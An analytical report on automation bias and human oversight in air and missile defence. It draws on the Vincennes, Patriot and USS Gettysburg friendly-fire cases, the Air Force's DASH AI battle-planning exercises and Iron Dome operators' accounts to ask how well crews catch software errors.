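CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. With both systems, operators can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. Both can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Because the systems are so similar, any difference in the mistakes crews make may come from how each service tells people to use them.

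There is good evidence that Army practice encouraged operators to trust the machine. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training stressed speed. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. Requiring human approval therefore did not provide an independent check in those cases.

The Vincennes fits the other half of the comparison because its crew identified the aircraft themselves, passed the identification on over voice circuits and fired by hand. This practice protected them from a machine's misidentification, but made it easy for a crew member's mistake to spread. Doctrine may therefore influence which kind of mistake a crew makes. It is unclear whether it also changes the total number of mistakes, and CSET cautions that mishaps remain possible even when an organisation has worked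 to reduce automation bias.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of doctrine, because the accidents differed in many other ways. The Patriot crew worked in a van, cut off from its headquarters and expecting ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was a cruiser with a large combat centre. The accidents were 15 years apart. Aegis ships have also had a friendly fire incident since then, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy fighter in 2024.

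The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes on the day of the shooting, is a closer comparison because it belonged to the same navy and tracked the same airliner. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian hajj flight, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying directly at it. Stress and position may explain the different judgements better than anything in the two crews' instructions.

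The Army's change of practice between its two shootings is the closest thing to a test of doctrine over time. Commanders added a human step after the first shooting, but the second still happened. The second shooting shows that a rule meant to slow the machine down can fail if the people applying it misunderstand the machine's mode, though one failure is not enough to show that the new practice was worse. To isolate the effect of doctrine, researchers would have to give similar crews different instructions and show them the same tracks on the same system.

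### What an accident report can establish

Accident reports are best when investigators can check what people remember against recordings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists how the first official account of the Vincennes shooting differed from Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators might have believed several sincere witnesses who wrongly remembered a descent, and designers would have looked for the wrong remedy.

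Investigators could not recover a record of what the captain and the air warfare adviser of the Vincennes did at their consoles, so they relied on testimony for the two people whose attention mattered most. The Defense Science Board found that there were often too few data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. The American investigators of the Vincennes also belonged to the military they were judging, and their finding of no negligent or culpable conduct by Navy personnel depended on standards of blame as well as on data.

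The larger limitation is that investigators start with a failure. They can trace the events that led to it and often identify one without which it would not have happened. They usually do not examine the days when an IFF set failed, a battery was isolated or an operator misread a screen, and no accident followed. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area in 1988. A condition that seems decisive in one accident may have been present on many safe days.

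Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 can seem reassuringly low per sortie or alarmingly high per engagement. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on a typical mission was about one in 20,000. But Hawley points out that Patriot made only 11 engagements, which means that two of 11 decisions to fire were wrong. Neither figure measures how well operators caught the software's mistakes.

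To calculate how often crews catch the software's errors, one would need to know how many friendly aircraft it wrongly classified as missiles and how often a crew stopped the engagement. If the software made two such errors and crews caught neither, their catch rate would be zero, whereas catching 18 of 20 would give a rate of 90%. Investigators would have the same two aircraft to examine in either case, and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of errors that crews caught.

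## Accident investigations: the USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the Gulf in 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles as the jets returned to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser shot one down and narrowly missed the other, and all four aviators survived. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg used Aegis, but this time faulty equipment kept much of the evidence that the jets were friendly off the screens. People who had such evidence did not get it to the captain in time.

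### How two friends became unknown tracks

A few hours earlier, aircraft from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman had made their first strike on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the carrier's group of ships had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the crew had good reason to expect more.

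The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole group but took no part in planning the strike, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times reports that that night's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors.

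Two systems should have shown that the returning jets were friendly, IFF and Link 16, a network over which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and report their own positions. Both had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to show encrypted ones, or did not match replies with tracks from the network on which ships share radar data. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, but the outage ended at least two hours before the shots, so operators could easily have assumed that the network was working again. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked.

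The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship also had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that it could recover its helicopter. The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble too. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the two jets "unknown".

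Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that, with the group under attack, its ships were to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is in effect a weapons free order. This rule made an unknown label dangerous that night, because a lost IFF reply was enough to make a friendly aircraft a target.

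Aegis has a safeguard against this. It automatically queries a target before every shot and will not fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. But the safeguard and the identification rely on the same replies, so if the ship's computer loses the reply, both fail.

### Who knew that the jets were friendly

Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the events, so the details are less certain than the Navy's published findings. Eyer's account is useful because it traces what individual operators knew.

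| Evidence that a jet was friendly | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| One operator received a valid IFF reply | The ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, then detected the jet again and took it for a missile |
| Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions | The operator reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's computer |
| The jet's position reports over Link 16 | These also got stuck, or the jet was not sending them |
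| Someone on the carrier knew the jet was friendly | That person said so on the air defence radio circuit, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act |

The two explanations for the missing position reports would require different repairs, one to the ship and one to the aircraft. In its findings, the Navy listed a problem with position reports among the ship's defects, which supports the explanation that the fault was on the ship.

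According to Eyer, all three kinds of message got stuck in the same part of Aegis, and the Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship about the faults. TWZ reports that a Navy officer later said the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects. If the problem was that widespread, it can't fully explain why the Gettysburg fired. Other crews were using the same system in the same campaign, but Business Insider calls the Gettysburg's mistake the most serious friendly fire incident of the Red Sea fighting.

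Some mistakes cause no loss. Business Insider also describes a German warship that targeted an American MQ-9 drone by accident in February 2024. No one caught the error, but the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### Why investigators judged the decision wrong

The investigators concluded that, given all the information available, the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports. "Multiple data points" indicated that the jets were friendly. The investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. He had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it.

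This standard is reasonable for the ship as a whole but harsher on the captain. If one operator had an IFF reply and another had identified the jet's radar, the crew had enough information to hold fire, even if none of it reached him. Criticism of his earlier preparation is fairer, because he would have had days to prepare but only moments to judge a track. Investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills.

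It is uncertain how long the captain had to decide. Because the ship had reduced its radar coverage, it may not have detected the jets again until they were close, which would have left him much less time. The investigators nevertheless found that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Both can be true, since the carrier's staff could have known about the returning aircraft long before the captain saw an unidentified track.

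U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names a lack of "forceful backup" as one of three contributing causes. This is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The other two causes were too little joint training and a lack of cohesion in the group. In the 45 days before the shooting, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the group it was supposed to protect. A member of the group's staff told investigators that they had wanted more than two days of sailing together, because they never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

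Separation makes it harder to object. An operator who hears a stranger on the radio call a track friendly has to decide quickly how much that person knows, and the caller may assume that the cruiser has better information. Practising together would help with both problems. Telling people to be more assertive would probably help less, particularly if they don't know which of their instruments are broken.

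Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the crew was relying on IFF and a data link, and the Navy's published causes do not include AI. The operators on watch had received no warning that the equipment was unreliable.

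Responsibility also extended above the ship to Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa. He accepted that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency. The Navy blacked out many of the investigators' conclusions, including those on accountability, so the public version only partly shows how they divided the blame.

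### Five minutes without an order

The Gettysburg fired its two missiles about a minute apart. The first jet's crew watched a missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a drone, then ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and the next launch, switched on their afterburners and kept flying. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

On the carrier, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

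The admiral's staff had the role of a human on the loop, although they were supervising a crew rather than a machine. Eyer calls the arrangement "command by negation", in which the cruiser acts unless the admiral or the watch captain intervenes. Hesitation had the same effect as it would with a machine. The launches were a minute apart, so even an order given after two minutes would have been too late for the second jet.

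The second shot is in some ways better evidence about oversight than the first, because by then people had information from outside the faulty IFF display that contradicted the label. They still had to connect a distress call with the right ship and the right track, then get an order through on a busy circuit. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire.

The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. If someone recognised the mistake, the crew caught one of three. But the firing may equally have already stopped for another reason, in which case the crew caught none.

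### What the same data would have done to an aid

A decision aid that used the ship's IFF and Link 16 data would probably have made the mistake more convincing. In the earlier IFF example, a silent track is 91% likely to be hostile during a raid in which half of all tracks are hostile.

Now suppose that a fault in the ship's own computer blocks every reply half the time. The fault makes 55% of friends look silent instead of 10%, and the correct probability falls to 64%. Suppose also that 90% of friends, and no hostiles, normally send position reports, and that the same fault blocks those too. An aid that doesn't know about the fault will treat the missing reports as fresh evidence:

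| What the screen shows | Aid's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 91% | 64% |
| No IFF reply and no position report | 99% | 66% |

If hitting a friend is five times as bad as letting a hostile through, the crew should fire only when the probability that the target is hostile is above 83%. In both cases the crew should hold fire, but the aid would recommend firing. An operator who checked the IFF and Link 16 displays would find that they supported the aid's advice.

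Predicting the outcomes would not have solved this, because software can count the risk only to aircraft it has identified as friendly. Since all friendly aircraft were believed to have landed, a display of predicted outcomes could have shown no risk to them even when the target was one. That would have been worse than a plain order to fire, because the captain needed to ask about that risk and the display would have seemed to rule it out.

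The calculation assumes that the fault affects all evidence of friendliness alike. Data from another ship or a different kind of sensor would lower the aid's figure if they identified the aircraft as friendly and reached the aid by another route. The operator's report about the jet's emissions came from a different sensor, but it got stuck in the same computer as the IFF replies. Adding sensors is therefore not enough if all their data pass through the same software.

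### What a better aid could have caught

An aid could help by checking the equipment as well as the tracks. Suppose ten aircraft that the crew knows to be friendly are in the air, and five stop answering at about the same time. If each normally has a 10% chance of being silent, independently of the others, five or more would be silent about once in 600 checks. Software could detect that pattern and display "IFF unreliable" beside every silent track. It would also have to stop using silence as evidence, since a warning beside an unchanged 91% would leave the operator to correct the number.

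An intermittent fault is harder to detect, especially with only two or three known friends in range. If the warning appears during a real attack, it also leaves the crew with more doubtful tracks and less evidence to tell them apart. But that is an accurate picture of their situation, and a commander could respond by asking another ship for help or changing the weapons control status.

Some of the other failures also look preventable:

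- **The earlier IFF reply.** An aid could remember that a track had answered as a friend before the radar coverage was reduced, and suggest that a new track nearby might be the same aircraft. A jet flying at 250 knots covers about 23 km in three minutes, so after a long gap several tracks might fit.
- **The belief that everyone had landed.** The carrier could send a running count of the aircraft that had taken off and landed. If some were still in the air, the aid could query any plan to fire at an unknown track approaching the carrier.
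- **The friendly symbols on the carrier.** Software could compare the labels on different ships and alert both crews when they disagree. It is unclear whether the carrier's screens showed the jets as friendly before the first launch, so this might have helped only with the second.
- **The distress call.** Once someone challenged the first identification, an aid could propose a hold on other tracks that the crew had labelled using the same evidence.

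A hold on only those tracks would be safer than a general ceasefire, because real missiles could still have been on the way. An operator could approve it with a single action, which matters when the next launch is less than a minute away. The count of aircraft is perhaps the most attractive of these measures, because it does not depend on IFF. It needs a connection to the carrier, but the number changes only every few minutes, so it could be sent by voice if the data link failed.

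A decision aid could have done little to help when one person on the carrier spoke up once and was not heard, unless it could also understand the radio traffic. Even without advanced software, the people going off duty could have told the new watch that IFF was faulty, if they knew.

### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Friendly fire also brought down American aircraft during the war with Iran in 2026, but much less is known about those cases. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while press reports attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter. In December, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) still described the three as friendly fire losses without saying who had fired.

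What can be learned about decision aids from the losses depends on whether a missile battery or a fighter pilot fired. If a battery fired, investigators would need to establish how its crew identified the jets and whether it had the American flight plans and IFF codes. If a pilot fired, the evidence would come from a cockpit, with different sensors and perhaps a view of the target. A better display at a battery's console would then have made little difference, though a shared picture of where allied aircraft were flying might have helped in either case. The loss of three aircraft to the same ally also can't be treated as three independent errors, because one mistaken belief could have caused them all.

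On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles towards shipping and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, blaming "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this explanation as a preliminary assessment. Slayton adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly, and that a full investigation is under way.

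"Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot misidentified the F-16, that the pilot identified it correctly but aimed at something else, or that a weapon followed the wrong object after launch. An identification aid would address only misidentification. There is no confirmed link between AI and any of the losses over Kuwait or near Hormuz.

### An interceptor that lands on homes

A crew can identify an attacker correctly and still harm the people it is defending. One analysis attributed damage to housing in Bahrain during the 2026 war to a Patriot interceptor. The risk-to-friendly-aircraft column in the earlier display would not include this kind of harm, nor would a calculation that counts only the damage done by threats that get through.

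Including it can change the advice. Suppose each interceptor fired over a town has a 3% chance of landing on homes, and that this would be as bad as losing the most valuable target in the earlier example, worth 10 points. Each shot then has an expected harm of 0.3 points. With a 70% chance of a hit, firing is worthwhile only if the threat would otherwise do more than about 0.43 points of damage (0.3/0.7).

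The crew should still fire all three interceptors at the two threats in that example, because the third shot saves far more than 0.3 points. But stopping a cheap drone headed for an empty warehouse might be worth less than 0.43 points. If so, the crew would do better to let it through, but an aid that left out the homes would recommend firing.

The 3% is invented. A realistic figure would depend on the launch direction, the height of the intercept, where people live, how often interceptors fail, and debris from the attacker, which can fall on the same homes after a successful intercept. Engineers can estimate some of this in advance and give each battery a map of the directions in which a failed shot would do most harm. A crew with 20 seconds left could read the map much faster than it could weigh the probabilities.

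## Exercises: AI planners compared with human battle managers

The organisers of an exercise can record every decision, including the good ones, whereas accident investigators start with a failure. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run exercises in Las Vegas that compare AI planning software with serving battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In the best-known result, the best software produced workable plans twice as often as people did, in about a twentieth of the time. This is good evidence that software can draft plans quickly, but the published figures don't show how often a battle manager caught a bad plan.

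### What the crews and the software had to decide

The series is called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, software companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend about two weeks building tools for a particular decision, and crews try them in simulated battles. The decisions come from a model the Air Force developed in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that the model splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. The first three rounds covered one decision each, and a larger experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi") linked all three decisions in May 2026.

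| Event | Decision | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about an object, such as attack or resupply it | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on an identified target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full plan with routes, timing and support | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
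| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

These exercises cover air battle management in general, of which missile defence is only one part. The DASH 2 scenario was mainly offensive, with aircraft flying to the enemy's side, attacking and leaving. It involved missile defence because the available weapons included the Army's THAAD batteries and Navy destroyers, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. DASH 3 included a problem closer to air defence, protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. It also involved planning an air strike and finding new bases for aircraft whose base had been damaged.

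The software in DASH 2 received targets that had already been identified, so the exercise did not test identification. The crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado all made their mistakes at that step.

### How fast, and how accurate

In DASH 1, US and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. The crews always used the tools second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The Navy's trials of the TADMUS display avoided this by varying the order.

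Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2 the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

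The speed-up in DASH 2 depends on what is counted. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the series, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times as fast. It was 120 times as fast at producing a set of plans, according to the figures in the table, which came from Major General Robert Claude, a member of that team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides the times by the number of plans and finds the software 400 times as fast per plan. This figure is the least useful to a crew, which needs one good plan for each target and gains little from the other nine.

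The 2026 rounds have produced fewer numbers. In MASH, tools from different companies passed their results to one another through software built by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The figures in the table come from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes him comparing the crew's work with the tool to its work a week earlier, when the crew had had a week less practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled those of the previous rounds. Another DASH in July 2026 compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results for speed or accuracy.

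Linking tools also creates more points where an error can occur. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 73%. With 97% accuracy at each of the 13 battle management decisions, about a third of sequences would contain at least one error, unless someone caught the errors along the way.

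### What the 97% measures

The 97% is the score of the best tool in DASH 3, not the average. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams took part, but gives no score for the other six. The 48% for people appears to cover all their plans. Picking the best of several scores makes the winning tool look better than it is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each. The top score would average about 95%, and the extra 10 points would be due to luck. The real number of plans may have been much larger, which would reduce the effect of luck, but the fair test would be to give the winning tool new problems.

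Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the winning tool's developers had also put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages on the commander's aims and weapon performance, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

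The organisers had deliberately made the task hard for people. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A crew doing its normal job would probably do better than 48%. But in a real war crews may well face unfamiliar weapons and damaged networks, and software that retains every page of a briefing would then be valuable.

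The meaning of "viable" is less clear. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the scoring criteria or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A plan might fail because the aircraft would run out of fuel or because the crew left out a required detail, and the 48% would mean something different in each case. Air traffic control offers a better example of how to set a standard. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through a simulator course that a regulator had already certified for trainee controllers, and expert instructors helped assess them. The AI agents were therefore tested against a standard that predated them and that human trainees also have to meet.

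DASH 3 also made little use of weather, which had exposed errors in DASH 2 two months earlier. Some DASH 2 plans used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, when the weapons could not detect their targets. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. But choosing a real weapon that would suit the target on a clear day is not a hallucination, so the 97% does not show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds.

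### Whether people improved on the software

Claude concluded from DASH 2 that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cited the infrared weapon as an example of the fine detail the software missed. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. Models have improved a great deal since then.

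The case for having people check the software's output depends on how well they do it, which the published results don't measure. The final runs of DASH 2 compared people alone with people using the software, and the quality figures for DASH 3 compare people alone with the software alone. Neither comparison includes all three conditions, which are needed to show what the person adds. None of the accounts mentions planting errors in the software's output to test whether people catch them.

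The 48% figure from DASH 3 gives some reason to doubt that people would catch the flaws in a plan written by software. About half of the plans people put forward in that exercise would not have worked, and presumably they had not noticed the flaws. Mistakes are often easier to see in someone else's plan than to avoid in one's own, though, and reviewing a finished plan leaves more time to look for them.

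A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an operator catches half of the software's unworkable plans but also rejects one workable plan in 20. The result depends on what the operator does after rejecting a plan:

| Software's plans that work | After rejection, operator writes own plan (48% work) | After rejection, operator takes the software's next plan |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 98% |
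| 70% | 75% | 79% |

The operator helps either way with the weaker tool, but makes things slightly worse with the stronger one by starting again from scratch, because most of the rejected plans were good. The last column assumes that the next plan is as likely to work as any other. This is too optimistic if the plans share a fault, since software that doesn't account for cloud in one plan will probably make the same mistake in the next.

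### Three hundred options for each problem

A second plan is useful, but the 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 come to about 300 for each problem. If the problems were spread evenly over the hour, the crew would have had three minutes for each, enough time for one person to read 18 of the 300 plans at ten seconds each.

In practice the software has to select which plans the person sees. The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's aims and the changing situation, often with reasons. This makes the list manageable, but the ranking then largely determines which plan is chosen. Airline pilots in the diversion experiment tended to check only the first airport on the list when they were in a hurry, and a battle manager with 300 options would have even more reason to do the same. The validity of the top plan would then matter far more to the battle manager than the number of plans below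 it.

Ohlund wants many options for a different reason. A bomber might approach a target by several routes, each with different risks and needs for tankers or jamming. If the software has already worked out the alternatives, the crew can switch when the situation changes. A missile defence crew could do the same, for example when a battery runs out of interceptors halfway through an attack. The software can store these plans without showing them all.

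The plans shown to the crew should differ in ways that matter to a commander. After DASH 2, Ohlund said he wanted the next experiment to show each plan's risk and what it would gain or lose in opportunities and equipment. Software could then drop every plan that another plan beats on all the measures. If 300 plans were scored on three unrelated measures, about 21 would remain on average, compared with about six for two measures. Nobody could study 21 plans during an attack, but the software could pick out three: the one with the least expected damage, the one that saves the most interceptors and the one with the least risk to friendly aircraft. Even that short list is worth testing with a crew under pressure, because the assistant in Price and colleagues' trial distracted people when they were busy.

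### Where the saved time goes

The organisers mainly argue that software leaves people more time for the decisions that need them. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model behind the series, says in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* that it frees operators for high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". The DASH 1 figures are compatible with this, since a crew that handled twice as many decisions, each in a seventh of the time, would still spend about 70% less time on them in total.

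The evidence from MASH suggests the opposite. Sochia's crew used the time saved to complete four or five more tasks, which left about ten minutes for each. The DASH 3 tools needed less than a minute to produce a plan, so people probably still used most of those ten minutes. But they had five or six times as many decisions to answer for, with no more time overall. The organisers count this as a success. Ohlund had earlier praised the chance to carry out several attacks at once, and Breaking Defense describes the wider aim as completing the cycle of information, decision and order faster than the enemy.

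Both uses of the time can be sensible, and commanders can choose between them when planning an attack. A defending crew has less choice because the attacker decides how many missiles arrive. In the earlier example of a single missile, the crew had 68 seconds to decide. A tool that took 8 seconds would leave 60 seconds for judgement. If ten such missiles arrived together, those 60 seconds would allow 6 seconds for each, less than Kaza and colleagues' volunteers needed to classify one object.

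A faster tempo may also change what the person does. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that a human in the loop takes part in preparing the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person makes "some final decisions". Air defence usually draws the distinction differently, by whether the weapon fires if the person does nothing. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the exercises, said that a person would always make the final decision. A crew could satisfy Finney's rule by approving a plan every few seconds without thinking about it.

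### What airmen said about trusting the tools

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first because this kind of planning is so difficult. Nguyen came to see the tools as a good starting point, described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions", and trusted the tools more as a result. That trust is reasonable if the plans are drafts for a person to finish, but it would be a poor reason to approve one unchanged. In a short engagement, there may be no time to add the other 20%.

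DASH 2 participants were also positive, with reservations. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said the display helped because so many tasks arrived at once. DefenseScoop reports that the reasons the software gave made battle managers more confident. Captain Steven Mohan said the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, but he also saw them improve during the event as airmen taught the developers the language of the job.

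These comments come from people who had helped shape the tools, often sitting beside the developers, and some appear only in the Air Force's own publicity. Still, they show that serving airmen can find such software useful after a few days. However, The War Zone describes an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

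Crews' comfort with AI tools is useful only if they are more comfortable with the better ones. The DASH series is well suited to testing this, because seven teams' tools worked on the same kind of problem and some were better than others. Researchers could check whether crews accepted more plans from the better tools, and whether they became more careful after seeing a tool fail.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle management programmes, wants to keep the software's tasks narrow for now. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that this lets operators sense what the results should look like and question those that seem wrong. But the tools were useful in DASH 2 partly because they suggested options that operators would not have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger realised that a satellite might do a job for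 which he would normally have sent a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. He also said he was not trained to make full use of other services' systems. An Air Force battle manager without that training could not easily tell whether a recommended shot from a Navy destroyer was sound, and would need to ask someone who knew the ship.

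## Combat records: what fielded systems automate and what people still decide

The exercises tested software that companies had written in about two weeks, whereas Israeli crews have used Iron Dome's advice in combat since 2011. Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land, and its officers say a person decides whether to fire. Patriot, Aegis and some close-in guns can fire without waiting for a person to approve. Officers' accounts show how little time operators have to act, but governments' published success rates do not show how often operators corrected the software.

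### How Iron Dome predicts an impact

An unguided rocket coasts once its motor stops, so its position and velocity largely determine where it will land. Take a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *w* and moving horizontally at speed *s*. Without air resistance, it hits the ground after

*t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*))/*g*

seconds, where *g* is 9.8 m/s², and lands a distance *st* further on. In an invented example, a rocket 2,000 m up is climbing at 200 m/s and moving horizontally at 300 m/s. It will land about 49 seconds later and 14.7 km away. Real software also has to allow for drag and wind.

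If the radar's estimates of both speeds are typically off by 1%, the predicted landing point is typically off by about 180 m. A rocket predicted to land 400 m short of a town then has about a 1% chance of reaching it, and one predicted to land 100 m short has a 29% chance. Somebody therefore has to decide how wide a margin to draw around each town. Waiting would make the prediction more accurate, because the same 1% errors shift the predicted landing point by only about 30 m once the rocket has fallen back to an altitude of 2,000 m, but by then it is 8 seconds from the ground.

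*Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an article in the trade magazine Defense Update, describes how Iron Dome's software handles threatening rockets. The software marks them in red and, within a few seconds, compares more than 800 ways of intercepting each one. It observes no-fire zones and tries to limit damage on the ground and danger to friendly aircraft. It then suggests one solution and sends the operator a request.

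Iron Dome is therefore a working but narrow outcome-oriented aid. It predicts what will happen if the crew holds fire, and appears to treat the other consequences as limits on its proposal instead of showing them as separate figures for the officer to weigh.

### What the officer decides

In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* (2017), Lieutenant Dima Kisilov describes approving an interception over the resort of Eilat. Four targets appeared late one evening, without any intelligence warning. The system also picks up birds and clouds, and rockets from the fighting inside Sinai may have nothing to do with Israel, so Kisilov had to judge what the targets were. The whole episode took 14 seconds, but he had time to ask a technician, who was seeing slightly different data, and he fired when the technician agreed.

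Other officers have had less time. Lieutenant O, who commanded Iron Dome shifts around Haifa, told The Jerusalem Post (*From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*) that some incidents leave three to five seconds. He approves some interceptions and lets other rockets fall. Kisilov said the system has no "auto-pilot". His statement is good evidence of how his battery worked, but it doesn't establish that the software lacks an automatic mode.

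These are interviews with officers whose shots succeeded. They show that a person presses the button, but that doesn't establish that the person's judgement changes the result. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out the argument that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgement over the use of force. Kisilov's question to the technician was more than a reflex, but he could not have asked it with only three seconds available.

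### Ten interceptors at machine-gun fire

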